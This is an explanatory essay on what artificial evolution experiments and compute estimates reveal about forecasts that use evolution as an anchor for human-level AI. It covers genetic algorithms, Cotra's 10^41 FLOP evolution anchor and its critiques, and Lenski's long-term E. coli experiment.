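# What artificial evolution experiments say about AI forecasts based on evolution

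## The argument that computers can repeat what evolution did

Natural selection produced human intelligence. Since the mid-twentieth century, some computer scientists and philosophers have argued that if an unguided process could make minds, people with computers should be able to make them too, perhaps before long. These evolutionary arguments for AI appear in forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive and in estimates of how much computing power it will take.

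Over the same decades, researchers have been running evolution on computers. An evolutionary algorithm is a program that repeatedly copies, varies and selects candidate solutions to a problem. *Genetic Algorithms* (Mitchell, 1995) lists uses including circuit layout, job scheduling, weather prediction and models of the immune system. Artificial life researchers build lifelike systems, some of which evolve, in software, hardware or chemistry. Although none of these experiments comes near the scale of life on Earth, researchers can count what went into them and what came out, which is rarely possible with nature, so the experiments offer a check on the forecasts.

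### Selection as a procedure

Selection needs a population whose members vary and differ in how well they do, and copying that favours the ones that do better. In nature, an organism's fitness is its chance of living to reproduce, or the number of its offspring, and nobody has to calculate it. In a program, somebody usually has to write a rule for scoring candidates, called the fitness function. Scoring one candidate once is a fitness evaluation, and the computation an evolutionary algorithm uses is usually measured in these evaluations. The variation operator is the procedure that produces the changed copies.

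The genetic algorithm, which John Holland invented in the 1960s, is the best-known kind of evolutionary algorithm. *An Introduction to Genetic Algorithms* (Mitchell, 1996) gives a small example with a population of four eight-bit strings, where a string's fitness is the number of ones in it. The program picks parents at random, with each string's chance of being picked proportional to its fitness. Most pairs of parents then swap all the bits after a random point (crossover), and each bit of the offspring has a one-in-a-thousand chance of flipping (mutation).

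The average fitness starts at 3. The expected number of draws is two for the string 11101110, which scores 6, and one third for 00100000, which scores 1. Suppose the lottery pairs 11101110 with both 00110100 and 00100000. The first pair swaps tails after the first bit, giving 01101110 and 10110100, and the second pair is copied exactly. Mutation then flips two bits, which is unusually many for so few bits, changing 10110100 to 10110000 and the copy of 11101110 to 01101110. The best string is gone, but the average fitness has risen to 3.5.

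Mitchell's example stops there, but it could continue with a second round in which 10110000 and 01101110 swap their last four bits. One child, 10111110, gets the better half of each parent and scores 6. The other, 01100000, gets the worse halves and scores 2. If the two copies of 01101110 reproduce unchanged, the average score is now 4.5.

| Start (fitness) | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|
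| 00000110 (2) | 10110000 (3) | 10111110 (6) |
| 11101110 (6) | 01101110 (5) | 01100000 (2) |
| 00100000 (1) | 00100000 (1) | 01101110 (5) |
| 00110100 (3) | 01101110 (5) | 01101110 (5) |
| Average 3 | Average 3.5 | Average 4.5 |

Twelve evaluations have raised the average by half. However, no string in the table has a one in the last place, and crossover can't introduce one because it only recombines existing strings. That takes a mutation, which at a rate of one in a thousand requires 1,000 new strings on average. Only 256 different strings exist, so listing them all would be faster. Real problems have strings far too long for that, and larger populations, which make such a gap less likely. Even so, selection does not create the variation it acts on.

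### How the argument took shape

Turing (1950) had already outlined the idea in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. He proposed building a machine that resembled a child's mind and then educating it. He thought nobody would get the child machine right at the first attempt, so he expected a series of trials much like evolution, in which the machine's structure would correspond to heredity, changes to it to mutation, and the experimenter's judgment to natural selection. He hoped this would be faster than evolution, because survival is a slow way to measure an advantage, and an experimenter who can trace the cause of a weakness need not wait for a random mutation to fix it.

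By 1976, the argument had become one about feasibility. In *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, Moravec (1976) pointed to octopuses and crows, whose abilities evolved separately from those of mammals, and reasoned that intelligence may not be as hard to build as people sometimes assume. He compared this to flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible before any engineer managed it. Once engines were strong enough, engineers overtook the birds within a few decades. Moravec thought AI still lacked the computing power it needed. He estimated that computers fell short of intelligent nervous systems by a factor of about a million, and thought the electronics of the day could close the gap in a decade.

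That factor is the computing power needed to run a brain, which Moravec estimated partly from the human visual system. It does not include the computation needed for the search that produced the brain. Moravec thought people could shorten that search because human culture also tries out possibilities and combines the successes, but with foresight and communication. He estimated that culture develops new capabilities orders of magnitude (factors of ten) faster than biology does.

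*Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), which survives in the computer files of John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, disputes the essay. It argues that there was no guarantee the ideas of the time would yield human-level intelligence, even with a billion times the processing power. It also objects that "not every possibility of design is also a possibility of evolution", so the presence of neural nets in animals is no argument for building them. This objection weakens Moravec's argument but equally helps engineers, since it leaves them designs that evolution could not reach.

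In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) argues from the premises that evolution produced human-level intelligence and that, if evolution could do this, we can do it before long. He concludes that human-level AI will come before long, unless disaster, disinclination or active prevention gets in the way. He allows "before long" to mean within centuries. He thinks we can match evolution because people have intelligence and forethought, while evolution works without either.

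Chalmers also listed ways to resist the argument. Someone might hold that evolution had supernatural help, an enormous amount of luck, or a history too complex for anyone to duplicate. In reply, he added the words "mechanically and nonmiraculously" to both premises, so anyone who believes in miracles or extraordinary luck has to deny that evolution produced intelligence in that way. The change makes the argument clearer but doesn't resolve the worry about history, because a mechanical and nonmiraculous process can still be far too long and too large to run again.

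### Two versions, premise by premise

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, separated two arguments that are easy to run together. One of them, the argument from problem difficulty, takes evolution's success as a sign that the problem is manageable, whatever method engineers end up using. In paraphrase it goes:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. Its success means that human intelligence is "non-hard" to evolve.
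3. What is non-hard for evolution is not extremely difficult for engineers.
4. Engineers will probably manage, before too long, whatever is not extremely difficult.

It follows that engineers will probably build human-level machine intelligence before too long. The argument from evolutionary algorithms keeps premises 1 and 2 but replaces the rest with the claim that computers will soon be fast enough to repeat, on a human timescale, all the selection that produced intelligence. Genetic algorithms on those computers would then match some of evolution's results, including human-level intelligence.

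Shulman and Bostrom accept premise 1 and are willing to grant premise 4. They use "non-hard" in premise 2 to mean roughly that a smooth path of small improvements leads from the simplest nervous systems to human brains, so that most planets with life end up with intelligence. But workable designs could instead be so rare that intelligence evolves on only one in 10^1000 planets with life. The inhabitants of that planet would also see that intelligence had evolved there. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because only some outcomes leave anyone to observe them. Premise 2 therefore needs support from the history of life beyond the fact that intelligence evolved on Earth.

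Premise 3 rests on optimism about human ingenuity, and the evidence for that has to come from the record of engineers and AI researchers rather than from evolution. Shulman and Bostrom point out that anyone optimistic enough to expect solutions even to extremely difficult problems doesn't need the evolutionary argument. A problem's difficulty may also differ between evolution and people. Shulman's lecture slides, *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, give fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission as examples of things that are relatively hard for evolution and relatively easy for modern people. Evolution explores small changes to what already works, using large populations and many generations, while people have much less time but can use theory and planning. A problem could therefore be easier for evolution if its solution takes a vast number of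 trials and very little theory.

The plausibility of the hardware claim depends on how much of evolution researchers would have to repeat, and they could skip much of it. Computers run on electricity, so nobody needs to evolve the chemistry that gives cells their energy. Natural selection was also a wasteful way of producing intelligence. Brains use energy and can slow maturation, so the cleverer animal does not always leave more offspring. Much selection went into contests between immune systems and parasites, and mutations that had always been lethal kept occurring. Shulman and Bostrom expected that an engineer could avoid such waste fairly easily.

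The fitness function, however, typically takes more computation than any other part of an evolutionary algorithm. To score a candidate mind, a program may have to simulate its brain development, learning and thinking, and it needs a world to test the mind in. Natural evolution took place in the physical world, so it did not need a simulated one. Shulman and Bostrom thought that an artificial environment built to reward abstract reasoning would work better than a faithful copy of the ancestral environment, but they could not say whether all the savings in computation would total 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. They found that without large savings, even another century of Moore's law, the regular growth in computing power, would not be enough, and they doubted that this version of the argument succeeds.

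Another difficulty would remain even with more hardware. Shulman and Bostrom state the hardware claim in terms of "cumulative optimization power", as if a given amount of selection would have the same effect in any evolving system. *Frontiers in Evolutionary Computation* (Millhouse, Moses and Mitchell, 2021), a report on a Santa Fe Institute workshop, gives some reason to doubt this. It describes several respects in which evolutionary computation lags behind biology, including major transitions in design, the complex mapping from genes to bodies, and open-ended evolution (roughly, evolution that keeps producing new and often more complex adaptations without levelling off). It adds that researchers do not sufficiently understand which features of biological evolution give it these advantages, or how to build them into useful algorithms. Until they do, faster computers may only speed up a process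 that lacks those features.

### Proof, recipe or upper bound

Forecasters use evolution in three ways, and the same experiment can matter a lot for one and hardly at all for another.

The most modest version of the argument uses evolution as proof that intelligence is possible. It requires only that brains arose by natural processes that machines could in principle match, and it does not predict when machines will match them. An evolutionary algorithm's failure to produce anything clever does not weaken this version, because brains did evolve.

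Using evolution as a recipe means predicting that someone will get intelligence by running selection on a large enough computer, which is a much bolder forecast. It depends on both the hardware claim and artificial selection continuing to convert computation into adaptation roughly as living things have. Experiments in which selection stalls are direct evidence against this forecast.

For quantitative forecasts, the argument matters most as an upper bound. Shulman's slides give the basic idea that if evolution can produce a feature, that puts a ceiling on how difficult the feature is to produce. Forecasters express this ceiling in FLOP (arithmetic operations on a computer). The best-known figure is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 evolution anchor, an estimate that the nervous systems of our evolutionary ancestors and their contemporaries performed about 10^41 FLOP. It serves as a soft upper bound on the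 computation needed to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

People can use the bound without expecting anyone to evolve an AI, but it does depend on evolution being enough if every other method failed. It might not be enough, because intelligence may have evolved on Earth by luck, the estimate may leave out the computation needed to simulate the environment, or nobody may know how to set the process up. Even a sound bound can be so far above the computation actually needed that it helps little in predicting when AI will arrive.

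### What experiments can test

The claim that artificial evolution is "faster than biology" is ambiguous. It can mean more generations per day, more candidates tested, or more adaptation per unit of computation. A laptop can take the bit-string example through thousands of generations in a second, which is faster than any organism breeds. But a run can still test few candidates by biological standards. Mitchell gives a typical population as 50 to 1,000 members and says a run often lasts 50 to 500 generations, so a run at the top of both ranges scores half a million candidates. By comparison, Shulman and Bostrom cite an estimate of 10^19 insects alive in the world.

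Neither count shows how much adaptation the computation produced. A fitness function that adds up the ones in a short string takes a handful of operations, whereas one that judges a mind might have to simulate a brain for years. Programs often get through generations quickly because their fitness functions take little computation. A forecast in FLOP needs an estimate of adaptation per unit of computation, which records for generations per day don't provide.

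Experiments can measure how much improvement selection yields per evaluation. Mitchell describes a case where the yield was high. The political scientist Robert Axelrod evolved strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each strategy was a string of 70 letters, with two options for each letter, so there were 2^70 possible strategies, or about 10^21. A run had 20 strategies and 50 generations, so it tested only 1,000. Most of the strategies that evolved resembled TIT FOR TAT, the winner of Axelrod's earlier tournaments, which opens by cooperating and then copies its opponent's last move. Many runs found strategies that scored substantially higher than TIT FOR TAT.

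The same experiment also illustrates what selection needs from the environment and the encoding. Axelrod scored every strategy against eight fixed, human-written programs, and the top scorers did well by exploiting weaknesses in several of them. Mitchell warns that these strategies might do badly against other opponents. Axelrod had also decided in advance that a strategy could remember exactly three previous games, so selection could not have produced one that remembered four. When he let the strategies play one another instead, cooperation at first died out, but after about 10 to 20 generations, strategies that returned cooperation and punished defection began to spread.

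Longer experiments can show whether improvement continues or levels off. Millhouse and colleagues report that at the Santa Fe workshop, the computer scientist Ken Stanley described a system in which mazes evolved together with the programs that solved them, and both grew more complex and more diverse. He conceded that the environments were still only mazes, however intricate they became, and he saw the lack of richness in simulated environments as a major limitation.

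The forecasts depend most on whether more computation helps. Researchers can test this by running the same system with larger populations, for longer, or in a richer world, and checking whether it keeps improving. If the gains level off despite the added computation, the total computation that nature used is a poor guide to what a computer would need.

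## Estimates of how much computation natural evolution used

Forecasters who use evolution to set an upper limit on the computation needed to develop AI have to estimate how much computation evolution used. No record of this exists, and most of what living things do isn't arithmetic, so forecasters usually consider only nervous systems. They estimate how many operations per second a computer would need to imitate each animal's neurons, then add up the operations over the history of animals.

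### Cotra's derivation of 10^41 FLOP

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) estimated how much computation it would take to train transformative AI (TAI) with 2020 algorithms. Cotra wrote the report at Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that funds work on AI risk. The report draws on six quantities from biology, which she calls anchors. The largest is the evolution anchor, which she calculated by multiplying three rough numbers.

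She first estimated how long nervous systems have existed. Almost all animals have neurons, so she dated the first nervous systems to when animals split from other complex life, about 600 million years ago. That is roughly 2 × 10^16 seconds, or 10^16 to the nearest order of magnitude. She then estimated the number of animals alive at any moment from the population of nematodes, a group of tiny worms. That population is between 10^20 and 10^22, and she used 10^21.

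The last number is the computation each animal performs. *C. elegans*, a well-studied nematode, has about 7,500 synapses, the connections between neurons. As Cotra told Daniel Filan, who interviewed her about the report, her central estimate is that a synapse fires about once a second and performs one to ten operations each time. She credited each worm with 10^4 FLOP/s, which gives:

10^16 seconds × 10^21 animals × 10^4 FLOP/s per animal = 10^41 FLOP

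Some later accounts get this figure wrong. Scott Alexander's review of the report, *Biological Anchors*, gives it as 10^43, which is a hundred times too high.

Worms account for most of the computation in Cotra's estimate of what it took to produce human intelligence. Cotra puts the human brain at 10^15 FLOP/s, as much as 100 billion worms, but there are so many worms that together they perform 10^25 FLOP/s, slightly more than the 7 × 10^24 of the world's seven billion people. The gap was far wider for most of human history. Shulman and Bostrom put the population before agriculture at under ten million, which at Cotra's figure per brain comes to less than 10^22 FLOP/s, a thousandth of the worms' rate. A million years at that level would add about 3 × 10^35 FLOP, a few millionths of the total, so the period in which human intelligence emerged has almost no effect on the estimate.

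Cotra wrote that she had not investigated these numbers very thoroughly and had spent less time on this anchor than on any other. She treated 10^41 as the middle of a very wide distribution, with a spread of at least five orders of magnitude and a longer tail toward lower values. She saw two reasons to lower the figure. Habitats determine the size of populations, which were probably far larger than an efficient search would need, and survival is a noisy test of ability. She also saw reasons to raise it, because she had left out the precursors of neurons, and simulating the DNA of the simplest animals might take more computation than simulating their few neurons. She left the figure unchanged, which she called "an easy fudge".

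She gives the evolution anchor a weight of only 10% in her overall forecast. Another 80% goes to the five anchors that require less computation. The largest single share, 30%, goes to the hypothesis that a network somewhat larger than the brain, trained on tasks lasting minutes to days with about 3 × 10^34 FLOP, would be sufficient. The remaining 10% covers the possibility that training would take more computation than the evolution anchor's estimate.

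### Shulman and Bostrom's estimate, reworked

In 2012, Shulman and Bostrom asked how fast a computer would have to be to simulate a billion years of nervous system evolution in one year. The answer is a rate, in FLOP/s, so it can't be compared directly with Cotra's total.

One estimate is based on the number of neurons in the world's animals. If each of the world's 10^19 insects has as many neurons as a fruit fly, about 10^5, insects have 10^24 between them. This is generous, since most small insects may have only a few thousand each. A further factor of ten for small crustaceans, birds, reptiles, mammals and other animals brings the total to 10^25 neurons.

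The computation per neuron depends on how detailed the simulation is. The simplest models of a single neuron use about 1,000 FLOP/s. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, which reproduces a neuron's electrical behaviour realistically, uses 1.2 million. Models that divide a neuron into many compartments use three or four orders of magnitude more than that. Models that treat groups of neurons as a unit could use two or three orders of magnitude less than the simplest single-neuron models. The rate needed to replay evolution in one year is the FLOP/s per neuron multiplied by 10^25 neurons and by a speed-up of 10^9. Multiplying this rate by the 3 × 10^7 seconds in a year gives the total computation.

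| Type of model | FLOP/s per neuron | Rate for a one-year replay (FLOP/s) | Total (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons | 1 to 10 | 10^34 to 10^35 | 3 × 10^41 to 3 × 10^42 |
| Simplest single neuron | 1,000 | 10^37 | 3 × 10^44 |
| Hodgkin–Huxley | 1.2 million | 10^40 | 4 × 10^47 |
| Many compartments | 10^9 to 10^10 | 10^43 to 10^44 | 4 × 10^50 to 4 × 10^51 |

Shulman and Bostrom published a range of 10^31 to 10^44 FLOP/s. The top of the range matches their inputs, but the bottom is a thousand times too low. A figure of 10^31 implies that a neuron needs only one operation every thousand seconds. They may have applied the reduction for grouped neurons twice.

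They wrote that a century of Moore's law would not close the gap. But the fastest supercomputer of the time ran at 10^16 FLOP/s, and they estimated that computers gained an order of magnitude every 6.7 years. A century at that rate adds about 15 orders of magnitude, which would just about reach their original low end of 10^31 FLOP/s. Their conclusion does hold with the low end corrected to 10^34.

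The corrected low end totals 3 × 10^41 FLOP, very close to Cotra's figure, even though she counted worms and they mostly counted insects. The two figures agree only if each neuron is counted as about one operation per second. More realistic neuron models raise the total by up to ten orders of magnitude, so the choice of model matters far more than the count of animals. Nobody has settled how much detail a model needs, even for the human brain. In *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, a review of the criticisms of Cotra's figure, Ahuja and Schmidt note that estimates for the brain range from 10^12 to nearly 10^22 FLOP/s.

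Running the replay over ten years instead of one would need a tenth of the speed but the same total computation. Adding processors can shorten a replay only so far. Simulating a billion years in one year leaves a nanosecond for each second of an animal's life, and a processor completes only a few cycles in a nanosecond. Simple neuron models usually advance in steps of about a millisecond, and each step depends on the one before, so a second of life takes a thousand consecutive steps. Even at one cycle per step, a complete replay would take centuries on today's chips, however many ran in parallel.

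Shulman and Bostrom thought that avoiding a complete replay of evolution could save between 5 and 25 orders of magnitude of computation, a range too wide to show whether the project is feasible. Saving 5 would bring the corrected low end down to 10^29 FLOP/s, which is far beyond any supercomputer, while saving 25 would bring it down to 10^9 FLOP/s, which a phone can manage.

### Adding the cost of an environment

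Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the "evolutionary anchor" of Ajeya Cotra's report*, objected that rerunning evolution would require simulating both animals' neurons and a world for them to respond to. He gave the example of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, whose training required simulating the Go board as well as the program. Sempere thought that including the world could raise the computation required many orders of magnitude above Cotra's figure. He did not know how large or detailed the world would need to be, and suggested a range from the video game Minecraft to the whole Earth at the precision of current atmospheric models.

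Jennifer Lin raised the same problem in her review of Cotra's report. According to Ahuja and Schmidt, she added that simulated brains need bodies, or at least senses and some way of acting in their world. Given the state of virtual reality, she didn't expect this to slow progress towards transformative AI, but she thought it could account for a significant fraction of the computation needed to rerun evolution.

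Ahuja and Schmidt estimate the computation in Sempere's two examples by assuming that each computer runs for 10^16 seconds. A home computer able to play Minecraft, at about 5 × 10^11 FLOP/s, would add 5 × 10^27 FLOP. A supercomputer used to simulate the atmosphere, at 4 × 10^13 FLOP/s, would add 4 × 10^29 FLOP, which is about four trillionths of 10^41 FLOP.

These figures are so low because each assumes a single simulated world on a single machine. The home computer draws one player's surroundings, whereas Cotra's estimate includes 10^21 worms. An atmospheric model divides the planet into blocks kilometres wide and does not simulate the soil that worms live in. Ahuja and Schmidt tried to improve the figures but gave up, partly because they could not tell how the computation needed would grow with the number of interacting creatures.

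Commenters on Sempere's post asked how detailed an environment could be simulated without adding much to the total computation. The neurons take 10^25 FLOP/s, so they allowed another 4 × 10^24 for the environment. Spread over the Earth's surface, that is about 10^10 FLOP/s per square metre, or 10^12 for a plot ten metres by ten. A high-end graphics card provides about that much, and one commenter thought it was probably enough for a detailed physical simulation. Sempere replied that creatures and objects would have to cross between plots, and that concentrating the computation where the animals are would make it harder to keep the world consistent. The commenter granted that the simulation would take a very long time to run, but saw no problem with that in a thought experiment. Sempere answered that forecasters then couldn't predict a date from the amount of computation available, because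 they would also need to know whether anyone could use it this way.

The answer changes if each animal needs a simulation of its own surroundings. At 10^21 worms, there are about two million per square metre, and each worm's share of the same budget is about 4,000 FLOP/s. Giving every worm a modest graphics card of 10^11 FLOP/s would raise the total to 10^48 FLOP, seven orders of magnitude above Cotra's figure. That is probably too high, since a nervous system running at 10^4 FLOP/s can't respond to most of the detail such a card would compute. The commenter who did this calculation thought that worms mattered little and that good graphics were needed for human-sized animals. But worms account for nearly all of the 10^41 FLOP, so an estimate that dismisses them should also use a lower figure for neural computation.

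Another reply was that the environment need not resemble nature. An AI could play fairly simple games for an enormously long time, or learn from text, an environment that takes almost no computation to run. Cotra expected the environment to take much less computation than the agent in it. Participants in the discussion also cited a passage in her report which estimates that game-playing programs and the games they play use roughly the same amount of computation. If that ratio held, the environment would only double the total. This is a reasonable argument about training AI, but anyone who makes it can no longer claim that nature has already shown the method to work, since no animal evolved in a simple game.

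Sempere's objection also affects the timing of any forecast that uses the anchor. Forecasters assume that better algorithms will steadily reduce the computation needed for training, at a rate based on progress in machine learning. One commenter pointed out that the computation needed to simulate an environment may not fall at the same rate. Simulating the environment could add almost nothing to the estimate or several orders of magnitude, and measuring how much computation a simulated ecology uses would help to narrow that range. Sempere recommended only small changes to most people's forecasts, of 0.1% to 10%, because the anchor had so little weight in them.

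### Counting energy or atoms instead

Ege Erdil based his estimate on sunlight rather than neurons. His calculation, as Ahuja and Schmidt describe it, treats the whole Earth as a computer with an energy supply of about 4 × 10^24 joules a year. The physical minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, known as the Landauer limit, is *kT* ln 2, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature. At 3 kelvin, close to the temperature of empty space, the limit is 3 × 10^-23 joules, so this supply would allow about 10^47 erasures a year.

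Erdil then made four deductions. He took off two orders of magnitude because the Earth's surface is at about 300 kelvin, and two or three more because one arithmetic operation takes 100 to 1,000 erasures. He took off another four or five because real systems don't reach the limit, and two or three because most of the energy never went into evolution. The deductions total 10 to 13 orders of magnitude, leaving 10^34 to 10^37 FLOP a year, or 10^43 to 10^46 over a billion years. Erdil settled on 10^45. The energy budget is well measured, but the last two deductions are rough judgments and account for most of the reduction.

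Ahuja and Schmidt tried to tighten the estimate by replacing the Landauer limit with the computational efficiency of a human. They reasoned that the average joule of sunlight must have produced less computation than a joule used by a person, so the human rate gives an upper bound. Their upper estimates were 2 × 10^40 FLOP using the whole body's energy consumption and 6 × 10^40 FLOP using only the brain's.

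These results don't follow from the stated inputs. A brain that uses about 20 watts for 10^15 FLOP/s performs 5 × 10^13 operations per joule, and a body that uses about 100 watts performs 10^13. The Earth's energy budget over a billion years is 4 × 10^33 joules, so the totals should be about 2 × 10^47 and 4 × 10^46. To get down to 10^40, Ahuja and Schmidt must have cut the energy by a further factor of two or three million, presumably to exclude sunlight that never fed an animal. Their ceiling is only as reliable as that cut. Even if 2 × 10^40 is right, it is only five times lower than Cotra's figure, a very small change given her uncertainty.

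The claim that people do more computation per joule than average also depends on what counts as computation. If only neurons count, it is very likely true, because most sunlight falls where there are no neurons. But cells also process information when they copy DNA and switch genes on and off. A Santa Fe Institute page on the thermodynamics of computation compares the biosphere's rate of computation with the sunlight reaching the Earth, and finds the biosphere orders of magnitude more efficient than current supercomputers. If this chemistry counts as computation, it is less obvious that the brain's efficiency is an upper limit.

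Ahuja and Schmidt recognised a more basic problem with both versions, which is that simulating a physical process can take more energy than the process itself used. A limit on how much computation the Earth's sunlight could have powered therefore does not cap how much a computer would need to simulate life on Earth.

The largest estimate includes everything physical. *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines*, by the pseudonymous blogger Meandering Moose, argues that a true upper bound has to go down to the level of molecules, because DNA is what changes in evolution. The calculation multiplies 10^10 people by 10^28 atoms each, then by a million to account for other life and the environment, and assumes one operation per atom per second. Over 10^16 seconds, this gives 10^60 FLOP. Ahuja and Schmidt report that the original gives 10^70, but the exponents add up to 60.

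All of the inputs are uncertain. The factor of a million has no stated basis, and one operation per atom per second is much too low. Simulations of molecules usually advance about a femtosecond at a time, so each simulated second takes 10^15 steps, and in each step the atoms affect one another. A realistic figure would be at least 15 orders of magnitude higher. The estimate is still useful because it gives some idea of how much computation someone would need if they didn't know which parts of nature mattered and had to copy all of them. Shulman and Bostrom called that kind of accuracy "utterly infeasible" and thought it very unlikely that intelligence required it.

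### What a count of neurons leaves out

Cotra's total includes only nervous systems. It leaves out growth from egg to adult, immune systems, the chemistry inside cells, and everything that evolved before the first neuron. Some of this is irrelevant to AI, but some may matter. Shulman and Bostrom mention an argument by the computer scientist Eric Baum that some of the progress needed for intelligence came before neurons, in how the genome is organised. If the genome had already become good at producing useful variations, every later animal benefited from earlier evolution that Cotra's total doesn't count.

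Starting the count further back would greatly increase the total. About 5 × 10^30 bacteria and similar cells are alive today. At just one operation per second each, they would together do 500,000 times as much computation as all of Cotra's worms, and over 10^16 seconds they would perform 5 × 10^46 FLOP. One operation per second is an arbitrary figure, but there is no agreed figure for a bacterium. Ahuja and Schmidt admit that measuring evolution in FLOP is "weird", and that the true number might not apply to a future AI even if someone knew it.

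Lin identified another omission, which is harder to quantify. Evolution searched among possible brains, and a rerun would need a space of possible designs that contains something as capable as a human brain. Nobody knows how to specify such a space. Lin pointed out that brains have more complicated wiring than the neural networks of 2020, with signals running both forwards and backwards, and that the wiring changes during an animal's life. She suggested working out the size of the space and then how much computation various methods would need to search it. Trying every design would give an upper bound.

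That bound would be useless in practice. The human genome holds about 750 megabytes, or six billion bits, so the number of possible genomes of that length has almost two billion digits. Baum very roughly estimated that between 10^30 and 10^40 creatures have ever lived, and he concluded that evolution can't have worked by brute force. Natural selection succeeded after trying a tiny share of the possibilities, so the way genomes build bodies must have made it possible to get from one workable design to another. An engineer who set up the search space badly could use 10^41 FLOP, or far more, and find nothing.

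### When the total is an upper bound

If an engineer's search turns computation into intelligence *e* times as efficiently as natural selection did, training would take 10^41 ÷ *e* FLOP, plus the computation needed to simulate any environment. Without the environment, that is 10^38 FLOP if *e* is 1,000 and 10^44 if *e* is one thousandth. The 10^41 total is an upper bound only if *e* is at least 1, and only for a procedure that somebody knows how to run, and counting worms or neurons can't establish either condition.

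A faithful copy of natural history would have an *e* of about 1, before the separate correction for luck. But it would have to include the bodies, cells and landscapes that Cotra left out, which would move the computation required towards the atom-level figures. Cotra's lower figure of 10^41 assumes that these don't matter or that an engineer can replace them with little computation. Sempere found the anchor persuasive because he accepted that literally rerunning evolution would probably produce something as intelligent as humans. That is a good reason to believe in some bound, but it doesn't support 10^41 in particular.

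Cotra had other reasons to think *e* was above 1. Machine learning had used vastly less computation than evolution and had already made substantial progress on object recognition and movement control, both of which natural selection strongly favored in animals. AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that plays the strategy game StarCraft, took about 10^23 FLOP to train. The worms in her estimate together perform that much in a hundredth of a second. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, according to an outside estimate that Ahuja and Schmidt cite, which the worms would perform in two seconds. If computation were equally productive in evolution and machine learning, these systems should be no more capable than the first animals with neurons.

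The comparison somewhat overstates the efficiency of machine learning, because GPT-4 learned from text written by people, whose brains evolution had already produced. This isn't a problem for predicting how much computation AI will need, since engineers have that text. But it matters a great deal to anyone who expects an evolutionary algorithm to reach intelligence from scratch, because the success of networks trained on human writing is no evidence that artificial selection is as efficient as natural selection.

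Marius Hobbhahn, another critic of Cotra's report, argued that evolutionary algorithms are inefficient, so he cut the weight of the evolution anchor from 10% to 3%. He kept the figure of 10^41 and changed only the probability that training would require about that much computation.

Cotra gave a 90% chance that the amount of computation in the evolution anchor, or less, would be enough with the algorithms of 2020, and thought someone could defend 75%. She also said that a search might fail at any feasible scale, because there could be so many mediocre solutions around every good one that any method researchers tried would get stuck.

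## What living populations and Earth's history show

Biologists can use organisms that breed quickly to investigate how much adaptation selection produces in a population, and whether a second run of evolution would end up in the same place. Neither can be learned by counting the operations in animals' nervous systems. Earth's history covers far more time than these studies, but it is a single run, and nobody would be here to study it if it had not produced intelligence.

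### Twelve flasks of bacteria

In February 1988, the biologist Richard Lenski started twelve populations of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* in flasks of dilute glucose. Each day he moved 1% of every population to a fresh flask, where the cells multiplied a hundredfold before the glucose ran out. That is 6.6 doublings a day, or about 2,400 generations a year. In *Revisiting the Design of the Long-Term Evolution Experiment with Escherichia coli*, Lenski writes that he wanted to explore how evolution proceeds and how repeatable it is. According to *The Forever Experiment*, whose author had argued for 30 to 50 populations, Lenski settled on twelve because his shaking machine held twelve flasks.

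The daily transfers continue under Jeffrey Barrick, who once worked in Lenski's lab. The Long-Term Evolution Experiment's *Return of the coli* reports 82,000 generations in September 2025 and 82,500 soon afterwards. Without interruptions, the experiment would have reached about 85,000 by December 2026.

A full flask holds about 5 × 10^8 cells, nearly all of them new that day. That is about a thousand times as many candidates as a genetic algorithm at the top of Mitchell's typical ranges tests in a whole run. Over 82,500 generations, the twelve flasks have produced about 7 × 10^13 cells. Cotra's method would count this as zero computation because bacteria have no neurons.

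Every 500 generations, the lab freezes samples that it can later revive, so researchers can make evolved bacteria compete directly with their ancestors. If the evolved cells double 1.5 times for each doubling of the ancestors, their relative fitness is 1.5. Wiser, Ribeck and Lenski (2013), in *Long-Term Dynamics of Adaptation in Asexual Populations*, used such competitions to trace fitness over 50,000 generations. A curve with a ceiling fitted the data less well than a power law, which has none:

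fitness after *t* generations = (1 + *bt*)^*a*

With *a* at about 0.095 and *b* at about 0.005, fitness is 1.26 after 2,000 generations, 1.45 after 10,000 and 1.69 after 50,000. Fitness rises by 26% over the first 2,000 generations, but by only about 0.4% over the 2,000 before generation 50,000. Late in the experiment, a tenfold increase in generations multiplies fitness by 1.24. Wiser and colleagues could derive this curve from two assumptions. The first is that beneficial mutations in different cells compete, because the bacteria do not have sex and can't combine them. The second is that each new improvement helps less in a cell that is already fit.

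Unbounded improvement may therefore be of little use to a forecaster if each gain takes vastly more generations than the last. But the curve describes growth in one unchanging flask, and a richer environment might offer more to adapt to.

### Replaying the evolution of a new ability

Much of the evolution in the flasks was repeatable. Michigan State University's *‘Evolution under a microscope’ going strong at MSU* (2025) describes how all the populations at first evolved in similar ways, with larger cells, changes in how their DNA was coiled, and a quicker start after each transfer. Virus evolution can be even more repeatable. In *Full-length genomes evolve in parallel in a long-term evolution experiment*, Regoes (2026) followed four separate populations of a bacteria-infecting virus for 412 generations and found the same complete genomes arising independently.

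The *E. coli* populations also differed. According to Michigan State University's *Evolution in Action*, several lost some of their ability to repair DNA, which raised their mutation rates and gave them the chance to adapt faster. The largest difference appeared in 2003, after about 31,000 generations, when bacteria in one flask began to feed on citrate, an ability no other population has acquired. The glucose solution had always contained citrate, but *E. coli* normally can't use it when oxygen is present. With the new food supply, enough cells grew to make the flask visibly cloudier.

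One possible explanation was an extremely rare mutation that could have happened at any time. Another was an ordinary mutation that worked only in cells that already carried certain earlier mutations. Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008) tested these explanations by reviving frozen bacteria from different points in that flask's history and letting them evolve again (*Historical Contingency and the Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population of Escherichia coli*). If the first explanation were right, the starting point should make no difference.

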